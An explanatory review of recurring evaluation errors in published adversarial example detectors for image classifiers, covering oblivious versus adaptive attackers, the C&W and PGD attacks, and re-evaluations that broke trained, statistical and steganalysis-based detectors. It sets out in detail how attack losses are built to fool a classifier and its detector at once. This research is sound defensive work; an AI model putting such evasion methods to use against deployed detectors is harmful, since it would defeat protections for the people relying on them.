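# Recurring evaluation errors in published adversarial example detectors

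## What a detector does and what its evaluation has to show

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly so that a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, gives it a wrong label. The standard case is a photograph. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* after finding that changes too small to see could switch a neural network's prediction on a test image almost at will. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, gave to a photograph by moving each pixel value by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that the problem is still open.

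Early defenses mostly tried to make the classifier label adversarial examples correctly. None had succeeded by 2017, according to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017). Researchers had turned to what seemed an easier task, which was to detect adversarial inputs and refuse to label them. An adversarial example detector is a program that does this. Researchers have published dozens of detectors, some with detection rates close to 100 percent on the attacks their designers tried. Many stopped almost no attacks once the attacker took the detector into account. The same few evaluation errors explain much of the gap between the published results and this performance.

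### The attacker's double task

Given an image $x$, the classifier $f$ computes one raw score per class, the logits $z(x)$, and outputs the class with the highest score as its label $f(x)$. A final step, the softmax, can turn the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The detector $g$ computes a single number $g(x)$, which is higher when the input looks more suspicious. The defender picks a threshold $\phi$, and the system rejects $x$ if $g(x) > \phi$. Otherwise it accepts $x$ and returns $f(x)$.

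An attacker starts from a clean input $x$ whose true label is $y$ and looks for an altered input $x'$ that meets three conditions at once:

$$d(x, x') \le \epsilon, \qquad f(x') \ne y, \qquad g(x') \le \phi.$$

The change must stay within the perturbation budget $\epsilon$ under some distance $d$, the classifier must get $x'$ wrong, and the detector must accept $x'$. An attack on a classifier without a detector needs only the first two conditions. A targeted attack has a stricter second condition, $f(x') = t$, where $t$ is a wrong class the attacker chose in advance. Attack papers tend to use targeted attacks because a successful one also achieves the easier task of causing any error. Defense papers should test against untargeted attacks, since resisting those is the stronger claim.

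A detector works, in the sense its designers usually intend, if an attacker cannot find such an $x'$ for most clean inputs. That is a claim about all attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one working attack is enough to refute a defense, while its designer has to show that no attack succeeds. Evidence can come from a proof or an attack, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe as giving a lower and an upper bound on robustness, respectively. A weak attack gives an upper bound too high to be informative.

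Nearly all the evidence for published detectors gives only an upper bound on their detection rate against the best possible attack. A detection rate of 95 percent means that the detector rejected 95 percent of the adversarial examples its designers made. The rate against the best possible attack can only be the same or lower, and how much lower depends on how hard the designers tried to beat their own detector.

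### Distances and datasets

Three distances are common in this literature. $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ between $x$ and $x'$. $L_2$ is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel, so under an $L_\infty$ budget of $\epsilon$ the attacker can change every pixel by up to $\epsilon$.

The same change to an image can have very different $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ distances. In a grayscale image of 784 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives an $L_0$ distance of 784, an $L_2$ distance of 0.28 and an $L_\infty$ distance of 0.01. Turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 in all three. None of the three matches human perception well, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which is best. Researchers use them because they are easy to compute and earlier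 papers used them.

Most detector papers test on one or more of three image collections. MNIST holds 70,000 grayscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 color pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet holds photographs in 1,000 classes. Inception v3, a network that researchers often attack on ImageNet, takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three color channels, or 268,203 numbers per image, compared with 784 for MNIST. For $L_\infty$ attacks, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) treats 0.3 as the standard budget on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.031, on CIFAR-10.

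The choice of dataset matters a good deal. When Carlini and Wagner attacked unprotected networks in their 2017 study, the average adversarial example lay at an $L_2$ distance of 2.05 from its original on MNIST and 0.169 on CIFAR-10, so MNIST required about twelve times as much distortion even without a defense.

### The standard attacks

Almost every attack in this literature uses gradients. The attacker defines an attack loss, a function of the input that measures progress toward a wrong label, and computes how a small change in each pixel would affect it. The attacker then changes the pixels in the direction that makes progress. The four attacks below were designed to fool only a classifier. To use one against a detector as well, the attacker has to change its loss to include $g$.

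The fast gradient sign method comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who arrived at it by thinking about linear models. Suppose a score is a weighted sum $w \cdot x$ of the pixels, and the attacker may move each pixel by at most $\epsilon$. The best move is to push every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. The score then grows by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ the number of pixels. No pixel has moved by more than $\epsilon$, yet the total effect increases with the size of the image. Neural networks, on this account, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work with the gradient in place of the weights:

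$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss for the true label $y$, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the true class a low probability. The attack takes only one step. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, it caused one type of network to misclassify 89.4 percent of altered MNIST digits, and with $\epsilon = 0.1$, it caused a related network to misclassify 87.15 percent of altered CIFAR-10 pictures. However, it was designed to be fast and does not search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

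*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), an $L_0$ attack designed to alter as few pixels as possible. At each step, JSMA uses gradients to estimate, for every pair of pixels, how much changing both would raise the target class's score and how much it would change the other classes' scores. Among the pairs that would raise the target's score and lower the rest, it alters the pair for which the product of the two effects is largest in magnitude. It repeats this until the label flips or the number of altered pixels exceeds a preset limit.

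Projected gradient descent, or PGD, turns the fast gradient sign step into a search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool for attacks with a fixed budget. The attack starts at $x$ or at a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x_{i+1} = \Pi\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(f, x_i, y))\big),$$

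where $\alpha$ is a step size smaller than $\epsilon$ and $\Pi$ is the projection, which pulls any point that has strayed outside the budget back to the nearest allowed one. Under $L_\infty$ that means clipping each pixel so that it differs from the original by at most $\epsilon$. For a targeted attack the sign of the step flips and the attack lowers the loss for the target class.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. This is good evidence that PGD can be trusted to find an adversarial example, if there is one, for the networks they studied, which had an ordinary loss and usable gradients. The evidence does not automatically carry over to a system with a detector, where the attacker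 must fool both the classifier and the detector, and the detector's gradients may be poor.

The Carlini-Wagner attack, often shortened to C&W, reverses the roles of budget and goal. PGD fixes the budget and pushes the loss as far as it will go, whereas C&W looks for the smallest change that produces the target label $t$. Its $L_2$ version uses gradient descent to minimize

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} z(x')_i - z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

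The inner difference is the highest score among the other classes minus the target class's score, so it is positive when another class scores highest and negative when the target does. The constant $c$ sets how much weight the search gives to changing the label relative to staying close to the original image. If $c$ is too small, the image barely changes and keeps its label, and if it is too large, the image ends up further from the original than necessary. The attack therefore finds $c$ by binary search, rerunning the descent for each value.

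The confidence parameter $\kappa$ sets how far the target class's logit must exceed its nearest rival's before the attack stops trying to widen the lead. Suppose the target has a logit of 7 and the rival 5, so that the rival's logit minus the target's is −2. With $\kappa = 0$, the loss is already at its minimum of 0, and the attack only tries to shrink the change to the input. With $\kappa = 5$, the loss is −2 and can still fall to −5, so the attack keeps widening the target's lead. A larger $\kappa$ gives adversarial examples that the network labels more confidently and that lie further from the original.

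Carlini and Wagner chose $\ell$ by comparing seven candidate functions on 1,000 random MNIST attacks, and reported a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, which earlier papers had suggested most often. Its gradient was about $2^{-20}$ near the clean image and about $2^{-1}$ at the adversarial example, so no single $c$ could suit the whole search. Logits vary far less, which is why $\ell$ uses them instead of probabilities. A badly chosen loss can thus make an undefended network look hard to attack, and this mistake is easier to make with a detector because the attacker has more choices to make.

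### Detections and false alarms

Measuring a detector's performance requires two numbers, because a detector that rejects every input catches every adversarial example but is useless. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector rejects. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly rejects. Both rates depend on $\phi$. The table gives invented counts for one detector at three thresholds, on 1,000 clean inputs and 1,000 adversarial examples.

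| Threshold $\phi$ | Clean inputs rejected | Adversarial examples rejected | False positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 600 | 1% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 900 | 5% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 300 | 980 | 30% | 98% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean input, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. A value below 0.5 means that the detector generally gives clean inputs higher scores than adversarial examples. Joining the three points above and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.96.

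The clean column of such a table depends only on the detector and the test images, but the adversarial column also depends on the attack. Fast gradient sign examples can give very different counts from examples built to get past $g$. A high AUC, like a high detection rate, applies only to the attack used to measure it. Neither metric shows whether the examples that got past the detector still fooled the classifier. Some later evaluations count an attack as successful only if it does both, evading the detector and fooling the classifier, at a stated false positive rate (a measure they call SR@N). Others report robust accuracy with detection, which measures the defender's success instead of the attacker's.

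### What the attacker knows

Researchers have graded attackers by what they know about the system since at least 2013, when Biggio, Corona and colleagues published *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. Carlini and Wagner adapted the idea to detectors in 2017 and defined three types of attacker.

The oblivious attacker, also called a zero-knowledge adversary, does not know that a detector exists. It runs an attack such as C&W on the classifier $f$ alone, and the evaluator then counts how many of the results the detector $g$ rejects. The white-box attacker knows the parameters of both $f$ and $g$ and can design an adaptive attack, whose loss accounts for the whole defense. If the defense makes random choices when it runs, Athalye and colleagues assume that this attacker knows the distribution of those choices but not the particular draw.

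The limited-knowledge attacker falls between the other two. This attacker knows which detection scheme the defender uses and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The attacker can still train a substitute, attack it with full knowledge and try the results on the real system, because adversarial examples for one network often fool another trained separately for the same task. Examples made this way need more distortion than a direct attack. With two unprotected MNIST networks, each trained on a different half of the data, Carlini and Wagner found that 98 percent of the examples they made for one also worked on the other at a mean $L_2$ distance of 5.1, compared with 2.05 for a direct attack on an unprotected network.

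A detector that fails against the oblivious attacker will also fail against the limited-knowledge and white-box attackers, because they can use the same attack. A detector that truly withstands the white-box attacker will also withstand attackers who know less. The limited-knowledge test therefore adds information only when the oblivious attack fails and the white-box attack succeeds. Of the three tests, a good result against the oblivious attacker is the weakest evidence that a detector works.

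### Families of detector

Most of the detectors in the re-evaluations belong to one of five families.

- A second neural network learns to tell clean inputs from adversarial ones, either as a separate program or as an extra "adversarial" class inside the original classifier.
- Principal component methods re-express images along the directions in which the training data vary most, and look for unusual activity in the minor directions.
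- Other detectors collect statistics from the classifier's hidden layers and check whether an input's internal activations resemble those of clean images.
- Stability tests add noise to the input, blur it or switch off random parts of the network, on the theory that a clean input keeps its label and an adversarial one does not.
- With planted traps, also called honeypots, the designer trains deliberate weak spots into the classifier so that attacks drift toward them and produce a recognizable pattern of activations.

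A detector network that takes hidden-layer activations as input belongs to two of these families. A few detectors belong to none, such as one that uses a method from steganalysis (the search for messages hidden in images) to examine differences between neighboring pixels.

### Four rounds of re-evaluation

Carlini and Wagner published the first large re-evaluation in 2017. They attacked all ten schemes from the first seven papers to propose detectors, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 or both. Seven of the schemes had no public code, so they had to rebuild them, and a rebuilt detector may be weaker than the original. White-box attacks defeated all ten schemes, although two made attacks on MNIST noticeably harder.

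In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from that year's International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Only one concerned detection. That method, by Ma and colleagues, uses statistics of hidden layers, and their paper did not present it as a full defense.

By 2020 evaluation habits had improved. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defense papers with some adaptive attack rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and then to nearly all. They picked thirteen recent defenses from three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and at least partly circumvented all of them. Five of the thirteen could reject inputs: two tests of stability under noise, a generative classifier with a rejection step, a set of detectors trained on adversarial examples, and a detector for speech recognition. The results show that including an adaptive attack was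 not enough to make an evaluation reliable, but they cannot serve as a failure rate for detectors in general, because the defenses were chosen for the variety of their ideas.

The fourth round covered only detectors. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) chose four that nobody had yet broken: the honeypot defense, Dense Layer Analysis, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector and the steganalysis detector. All four had appeared at established security, vision or AI conferences between 2019 and 2021, and all failed. For three of them, the team used the designers' own code and models.

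Nicholas Carlini is an author of all four re-evaluations, so they are not independent. The best check on their results comes from the designers of the defenses they attacked. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses. One group never replied, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked. The designers of the honeypot defense and of Dense Layer Analysis also confirmed the results after examining adversarial examples that Bryniarski and colleagues sent them.

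## Testing only against attackers who do not know the detector exists

An oblivious test, in which the attack targets only the classifier, fairly estimates how well a detector works against an attacker who does not know about it. Reporting the resulting detection rate as the detector's security is an error, because an attacker who knows about the detector can search for inputs that it accepts.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why such tests tend to report high detection accuracy. An attack that ignores the detector is a fixed procedure, so the altered images it produces have a fixed statistical distribution. The defender can generate as many of these images as necessary and train on them. Telling two fixed collections of images apart is an ordinary classification problem, which neural networks handle well. These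 tests therefore let the defender respond to a known attack, whereas in deployment the defender commits to a detector first and the attacker then looks for inputs that get past it. Once the attack depends on the detector's parameters, the defender no longer has a fixed distribution to learn.

### Two trained detectors on MNIST

Two detectors from early 2017 show how large the difference can be. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) built the detector into the classifier. They trained a network on the original data, made adversarial examples against it, and labeled these "adversarial". They then trained a second network on both the clean and adversarial images. For MNIST, the second network had eleven classes, one for each of the ten digits and one for adversarial inputs. Adding the extra class slightly reduced accuracy on clean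 images, from 99.2 percent to between 98.0 and 98.8 percent, and the network wrongly rejected about 0.5 percent of clean digits.

In *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) trained a separate network to classify inputs as clean or adversarial, without changing the original classifier. They reported over 99 percent accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Both groups went beyond testing against oblivious attackers. Grosse and colleagues wrote that they had to consider the strongest possible attacker, and they computed adversarial examples on the finished eleven-class network. However, they used only the fast gradient sign method and JSMA. Their "adaptive" attackers either switched from one of these attacks to the other or computed the examples on a substitute network. The group concedes in a footnote that optimization-based attacks such as C&W defeat its detection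 method.

Gong and colleagues ran what they called a second-round attack, applying fast gradient methods to a loss that contained the detector $g$ but not the classifier $f$. The detector still rejected every adversarial example, and they concluded that such examples are hard to disguise. The same attack on clean images made the detector reject nearly all of them. The attack could therefore push images into the region the detector rejects but never out of it, which is at least as likely to reflect a weak attack as a strong detector.

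Carlini and Wagner rebuilt both detectors and trained them on C&W examples made from the whole MNIST training set. They first simulated an oblivious attacker by running C&W on the unprotected classifier for each test image. The eleven-class network detected 98.5 percent of the resulting adversarial examples and classified half of the rest correctly, so the attack succeeded on fewer than 1 percent of images. The separate detector caught 98 percent. Both still worked when trained on examples from an untargeted attack and tested on examples from a targeted one. These results alone would have made detection on MNIST look close to solved, although both schemes did badly on CIFAR-10 even in this test.

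### Adding the detector to the attack

An attacker with full knowledge of the eleven-class network needs no new loss function. The attacker picks one of the ten digits as the target $t$ and runs C&W on the finished network. The C&W loss compares the target's score with the scores of all other classes, which now include "adversarial", so once the target scores highest, the network has both accepted the image and mislabeled it. This attack succeeded on every image, with a mean $L_2$ distortion of 2.26, 10 percent higher than the 2.05 for the unprotected network.

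The separate detector takes more work because the attacker has to fool two networks with one image. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a single function $G$ that behaves like a classifier with one extra class. Let $N$ be the number of ordinary classes, and let $g(x)$ be the detector's logit, which is positive when the detector considers $x$ adversarial, so that the threshold $\phi$ is 0. Then

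$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} z(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N, \\ (g(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j z(x)_j & \text{if } i = N + 1. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 8. If $g(x) = 0.5$, the extra class scores 12, so $G$ labels the image adversarial. If $g(x) = -0.5$, the extra class scores only 4, so $G$ returns the classifier's own label. This construction assumes that the highest logit is positive. The attacker can replace $z$ with $G$ in the C&W loss and target an ordinary class. Any image that $G$ assigns to that class has fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

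Many other functions would rank the extra class correctly, but most would be hard to optimize. The best value of the constant $c$ is roughly the inverse of the size of the loss gradient, so a gradient that varies widely causes the same trouble here as cross-entropy did on a bare classifier. If the attacker had used the detector's probability instead of its logit, the gradient would depend on the slope of the sigmoid function, which converts the logit into a probability. That slope is 0.25 at $g(x) = 0$ but only about 0.000045 at $g(x) = 10$, some 5,500 times smaller, so the gradient would be almost too small to guide the attack on an image that the detector confidently rejects. In $G$, the score of the extra class rises linearly with $g(x)$ for any given top logit. Carlini and Wagner describe the function as mostly linear and designed it that way so that a usable $c$ would exist.

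With this function, C&W again succeeded on every image, at a mean distortion of 2.31, about 13 percent more than without the detector. On CIFAR-10, the same attacks needed less than 5 percent more distortion. Both detectors had caught C&W about 98 percent of the time on MNIST, but it now beat them every time, and the main change was that its loss covered the detector. A detector can therefore catch 98 percent of oblivious attacks and still provide almost no protection.

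This makes the error fairly easy to spot in a paper by checking whether the attack loss contains both $f$ and $g$. If it contains only $f$, the attacker is oblivious, even if the paper calls the attack white-box because the attacker knows the classifier's parameters.

### Keeping the detector secret

An attacker may not need the detector's parameters, which a designer might argue no real attacker will have. Carlini and Wagner tested this by repeating their split-data transfer test with two eleven-class networks, one as the attacker's substitute and one as the defender's. The attack again succeeded 98 percent of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3, compared with 5.1 without the defense. They report identical results for the separate detector.

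Secrecy makes the attacker's task harder. The distortion more than doubled, from 2.26 to 5.3, and Carlini and Wagner noted when discussing another detector that people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at about 3.8. But nearly all of that increase also occurs with no detector, and the detector itself added 4 percent.

Grosse and colleagues had run a similar test and reached the opposite conclusion. They trained their substitute networks on the defender's own data, which should have helped the attacker, yet at most about 6.7 percent of the JSMA examples fooled the protected MNIST network. They took this as evidence that the extra class resists transferred attacks. The two experiments differ in several ways, including how much distortion they allowed, but most obviously in the attack they used. A test with a knowledgeable attacker is informative only if that attacker also uses a strong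 method.

### When adaptive results look like oblivious ones

The oblivious result also serves as a baseline for judging an adaptive attack. The clearest case comes from Mixup Inference, a 2020 defense that is not a detector. It blends each input with other images and averages the classifier's logits over the blends, which is meant to weaken an adversarial change. In the version Tramèr and colleagues examined, the input makes up 60 percent of each blend and the defense averages over 15 blends.

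Much of the paper covers oblivious attackers, but it also reports an adaptive attack. The table gives the accuracy on CIFAR-10 images attacked with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255. The underlying network keeps some accuracy without the defense because it had already been trained to resist adversarial examples.

| Defense in place | Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard | 42.5% |
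| Mixup Inference | Oblivious | 63.4% |
| Mixup Inference | Designers' adaptive attack | about 57% |
| Mixup Inference | Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive attack | 43.9% |

Tramèr and colleagues treated the small gap between the oblivious and adaptive results as a warning sign, since an attack that takes a defense into account should almost always do much better than one that ignores it. They found the cause in the source code. The designers had run PGD several times on each image and averaged the resulting adversarial examples. If every run is ineffective, averaging the results is unlikely to help. Tramèr and colleagues instead computed the gradient through the whole blending step at each iteration, and fifty steps of PGD then removed almost all of the apparent gain.

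Similar rejection rates before and after an attack can be a sign that the attack was poor. Gong and colleagues' detector rejected 100 percent of adversarial examples both before and after the second-round attack, which in hindsight was a warning. A detector that really worked would also produce similar rates, but no detector in the four rounds of re-evaluation turned out to be that good, so a poor attack is the first explanation to rule out.

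### Do real attackers know this much?

Results against oblivious attackers may still matter because real attackers may know very little. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also studied about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's deep-learning detector was unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, they found evasion techniques that have been known for decades. They argue that defenses that stop only attackers with limited knowledge are valuable because such attackers are more common.

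Kathrin Grosse, who led the work on the eleven-class detector, later found similar limits on what outsiders can see when she, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). Only 4.1 percent reported that outsiders had the access to both the model and its inputs that a white-box attack requires, compared with 34.6 percent for attacks that do not require access to the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about network intrusion detectors, whose gradients outsiders cannot see and which are not designed for outsiders to query.

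This evidence is useful but has gaps. An incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. The phishing pages were ones the company's detector was unsure about, so they would not have included a page that fooled it completely. The survey asked about the access that companies grant, which leaves out theft and leaks, and it covered outsiders but not employees. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" about whether real attackers compute gradients.

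An attacker can adapt to a detector without computing gradients. Apruzzese and colleagues looked at a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see. The teams knew the detector existed and changed their pages until they got through. The winning team needed 320 queries and relied only on its knowledge of phishing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could run much the same search by trying random changes and keeping the best. A gradient attack in the laboratory can therefore stand in for a slower search by an attacker with less access, though how well it does so depends on how many attempts the real system allows.

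The oblivious attacker in detector papers is not very realistic either. This attacker has every parameter of the classifier and can compute exact gradients, but does not know the detector exists. The contestants were in nearly the opposite position. A designer who wants to claim protection against ordinary criminals should test with the methods those criminals use, and C&W on the bare classifier is not one of them. Gilmer and colleagues extend this complaint to the whole field. They note, for instance, that people who illegally stream boxing matches evade automatic filters by cropping the video or filming a television screen, with no need to keep the change small.

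The main reply from security research is that a defense should survive disclosure. Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. Secrets leak, and a designer cannot easily know when one has. A detector's trained parameters are the nearest thing it has to a key, and the transfer test shows that keeping them secret did little to protect the eleven-class scheme. Athalye and colleagues add that a defense has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A detection rate measured against unaware attackers could stop holding as soon as the designers publish their method.

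Other fields that look for tampering in images had long assumed that attackers adapt to the defense. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues, 2018) describes two of these fields, multimedia forensics and steganalysis. In multimedia forensics, forgers try to hide the traces they expect investigators to check. In steganalysis, the analysts' opponents choose which pixels to change to make detection as hard as possible. Both fields define a strategic attacker as one who uses any available knowledge of the defense. The paper argues that machine learning should learn from their experience.

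Yet they made this error in their own experiment. They adapted an early steganalysis filter that predicts each pixel from its neighbors and flags images where the predictions are too far off. They tested it on MNIST using PGD with full knowledge of the classifier, and called this the worst case for a defender, but the attack loss did not include the filter. At a budget of 0.3, the filter caught 100 percent of the examples made against an ordinary network and only 4.7 percent of those made against a network trained to resist PGD. The second set of examples happened to change pixels more evenly, which brought them closer to the filter's predictions. The detection rate fell this far without any attempt to evade the filter, so there is little reason to expect it to hold against an attacker who tries. Combining the filter with the resistant network still gave at least 96 percent accuracy at every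 budget they tested, but only against attacks that ignored the filter.

Some later designers accepted that detectors should also be tested against attackers who know about them. *GAT*, which proposes another trained detector, describes earlier detection methods as valid only when the attacker does not know about them, and claims that its detector withstands white-box attacks.

Oblivious tests are still useful because they are easy to run and a bad result is enough to reject a detector. Tramèr and colleagues recommend them as a sanity check and suggest putting the results in an appendix. Carlini and Wagner thought that any detector should easily pass such a test if the attack is strong, but six of the ten detectors they examined did much worse on it than the designers' own results had suggested.

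## Mistaking traces of particular attacks or datasets for a general property

Designers who tested only against oblivious attackers often trusted the result because they believed they had found a property that every adversarial example must have. They expected that knowing about the detector would therefore not help an attacker. Usually, they had seen a few attacks leave a measurable trace, such as unusual pixel statistics or logits that shifted under noise, and inferred that all adversarial examples leave the same trace.

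The inference fails because an attack returns only one of many possible adversarial examples. For a CIFAR-10 image with no pixel values close to 0 or 255, an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 values vary over 17 levels, which gives about $10^{3780}$ permitted images. Any of these that the classifier gets wrong is an adversarial example. The one an attack returns depends on its loss, step size and stopping rule. Features shared by the examples it returns may come from these settings, or from a quirk of the dataset, and have nothing to do with why the classifier mislabels them.

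Grosse and colleagues argued explicitly for the inference. If adversarial images of cats followed the same distribution as the cats in the training data, the classifier would label them correctly, because it does well on that distribution, and they would not be adversarial. Adversarial examples must therefore differ statistically from legitimate data "by definition", and a good enough statistical test should find the difference.

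The argument is valid, but it does not establish that a detector will work. It compares altered cats with ordinary cats, and a detector is not told that an image shows a cat. A detector that could reliably determine this would already have solved the problem the classifier got wrong. The argument also does not show that a practical test can measure the difference, or that the difference is the same for every attack. Grosse and colleagues acknowledged part of this, noting that they could only test their hypothesis on existing attacks.

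### Detectors trained on weak attacks

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a middle layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. They froze the classifier, made an adversarial example from every training image, and trained the detector to tell the original images from the adversarial ones using that layer's activations. They used three kinds of attack: fast gradient sign, an iterative version of it with smaller steps, and DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the nearest class boundary and moves the image toward it. On an equal mix of clean and adversarial images, the detector was more than 80 percent accurate for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30 percent.

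Their own results already suggested that the detector was learning particular attacks. In a second experiment, on ten ImageNet classes, a detector trained on fast gradient sign examples was 89 percent accurate on that attack and 84 percent accurate on the closely related iterative one. It was only 61 percent accurate on the $L_2$ version of DeepFool, where guessing would give 50. Detectors trained on large perturbations also did poorly on small ones. The team concluded that detectors generalize to similar and weaker attacks, but an attacker can choose a different and stronger one. Detectors trained on DeepFool were an exception on the ImageNet classes, where they did well against all the other attacks, but this did not hold on CIFAR-10.

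The paper's introduction mentions that the C&W attack had no known effective countermeasure, but the experiments did not include it. Carlini and Wagner tested the method on it. Their rebuilt detector caught 99 percent of fast gradient sign and JSMA examples. On C&W examples, the best detector they could train caught 81 percent and wrongly rejected 28 percent of clean images.

Some of that drop may be due to the rebuilding. Carlini and Wagner found the detector very hard to train and sensitive to its settings, so the designers might have done better. But a similar thing happened with another detector, by Xin Li and Fuxin Li, which applies principal component analysis to hidden layers and passes each image through a series of simple classifiers. Its first stage had caught 80 percent of adversarial examples from an early attack on ImageNet, with no false positives. Carlini and Wagner trained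 and tested the detector on C&W examples, and it still found little trace of the attack. The first stage caught 62 percent on MNIST with 37 percent false positives, and 56 percent on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent false positives.

The weaker attacks are probably easy to detect because their changes are so regular. The fast gradient sign method changes nearly every pixel by exactly the same amount, and JSMA changes a few pixels as much as possible. C&W lacks this regularity because it changes each pixel only as much as needed.

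Metzen and colleagues considered an attacker who knows about the detector. They designed an attack on the classifier and the detector at once, which reduced the ordinary detector's accuracy to near chance. They then trained a second version against that attack, and its accuracy stayed above 70 percent. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the ordinary detector rather than the version trained against the attack, and their white-box attack defeated it completely with changes still too small to see.

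### Comparing whole sets of images

A detector that judges one image at a time has little evidence to use. Grosse and colleagues also tried an easier problem, in which the defender has one set of images known to be clean and must decide whether a second set is all clean or all adversarial. If adversarial examples followed a different distribution from clean images, the difference should be easiest to detect here.

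They used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{\lVert u \rVert \le 1} \big| \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[u(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[u(x)] \big|.$$

The formula uses the function $u$, within a permitted family, whose average differs most between the two distributions. In practice, MMD is computed with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two images are. The squared MMD is roughly the average similarity within the first set, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the two sets come from the same distribution, these terms nearly cancel.

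To decide whether an MMD value is large enough to matter, the tester pools the inputs, then repeatedly shuffles them into two new sets and recomputes the MMD. If the original value is larger than 95 percent of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the distributions differ. Grosse and colleagues found that 50 adversarial inputs were often enough to detect a difference, using attacks that included fast gradient sign and JSMA. This held for MNIST and for two non-image datasets, one of Android malware and one of medical data.

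Carlini and Wagner repeated the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test with C&W examples. They found no significant difference with sets of 100 images on MNIST or with the entire 10,000-image test set on CIFAR-10. They called MMD one of the most powerful tests of its kind and argued that statistical tests would not detect adversarial examples "without significant modification".

When a test finds no difference between two distributions, they may be the same, or the test may be poor at telling them apart. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the failure to detect adversarial data on CIFAR-10 for six attacks, including C&W, and attributed it to the test. Both earlier teams had used a Gaussian kernel, which scores similarity by the distance between two images. Gao and colleagues argue that this kernel treats the data uniformly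 instead of focusing on where the distributions differ, and that neither team had tuned its width. They replaced it with a kernel that compares hidden-layer activations of a trained classifier, and report that the test then detects adversarial data.

Gao and colleagues found that a test for differences between two sets of images can succeed for the wrong reason. The test's shuffling step assumes that the images in a set are independent of one another. Making four adversarial versions of each photograph breaks this assumption, and the test can then report a difference too often when there is none. A high detection rate might therefore partly reflect how the experimenter put the set together. Gao and colleagues corrected for this with a different resampling method, the wild bootstrap.

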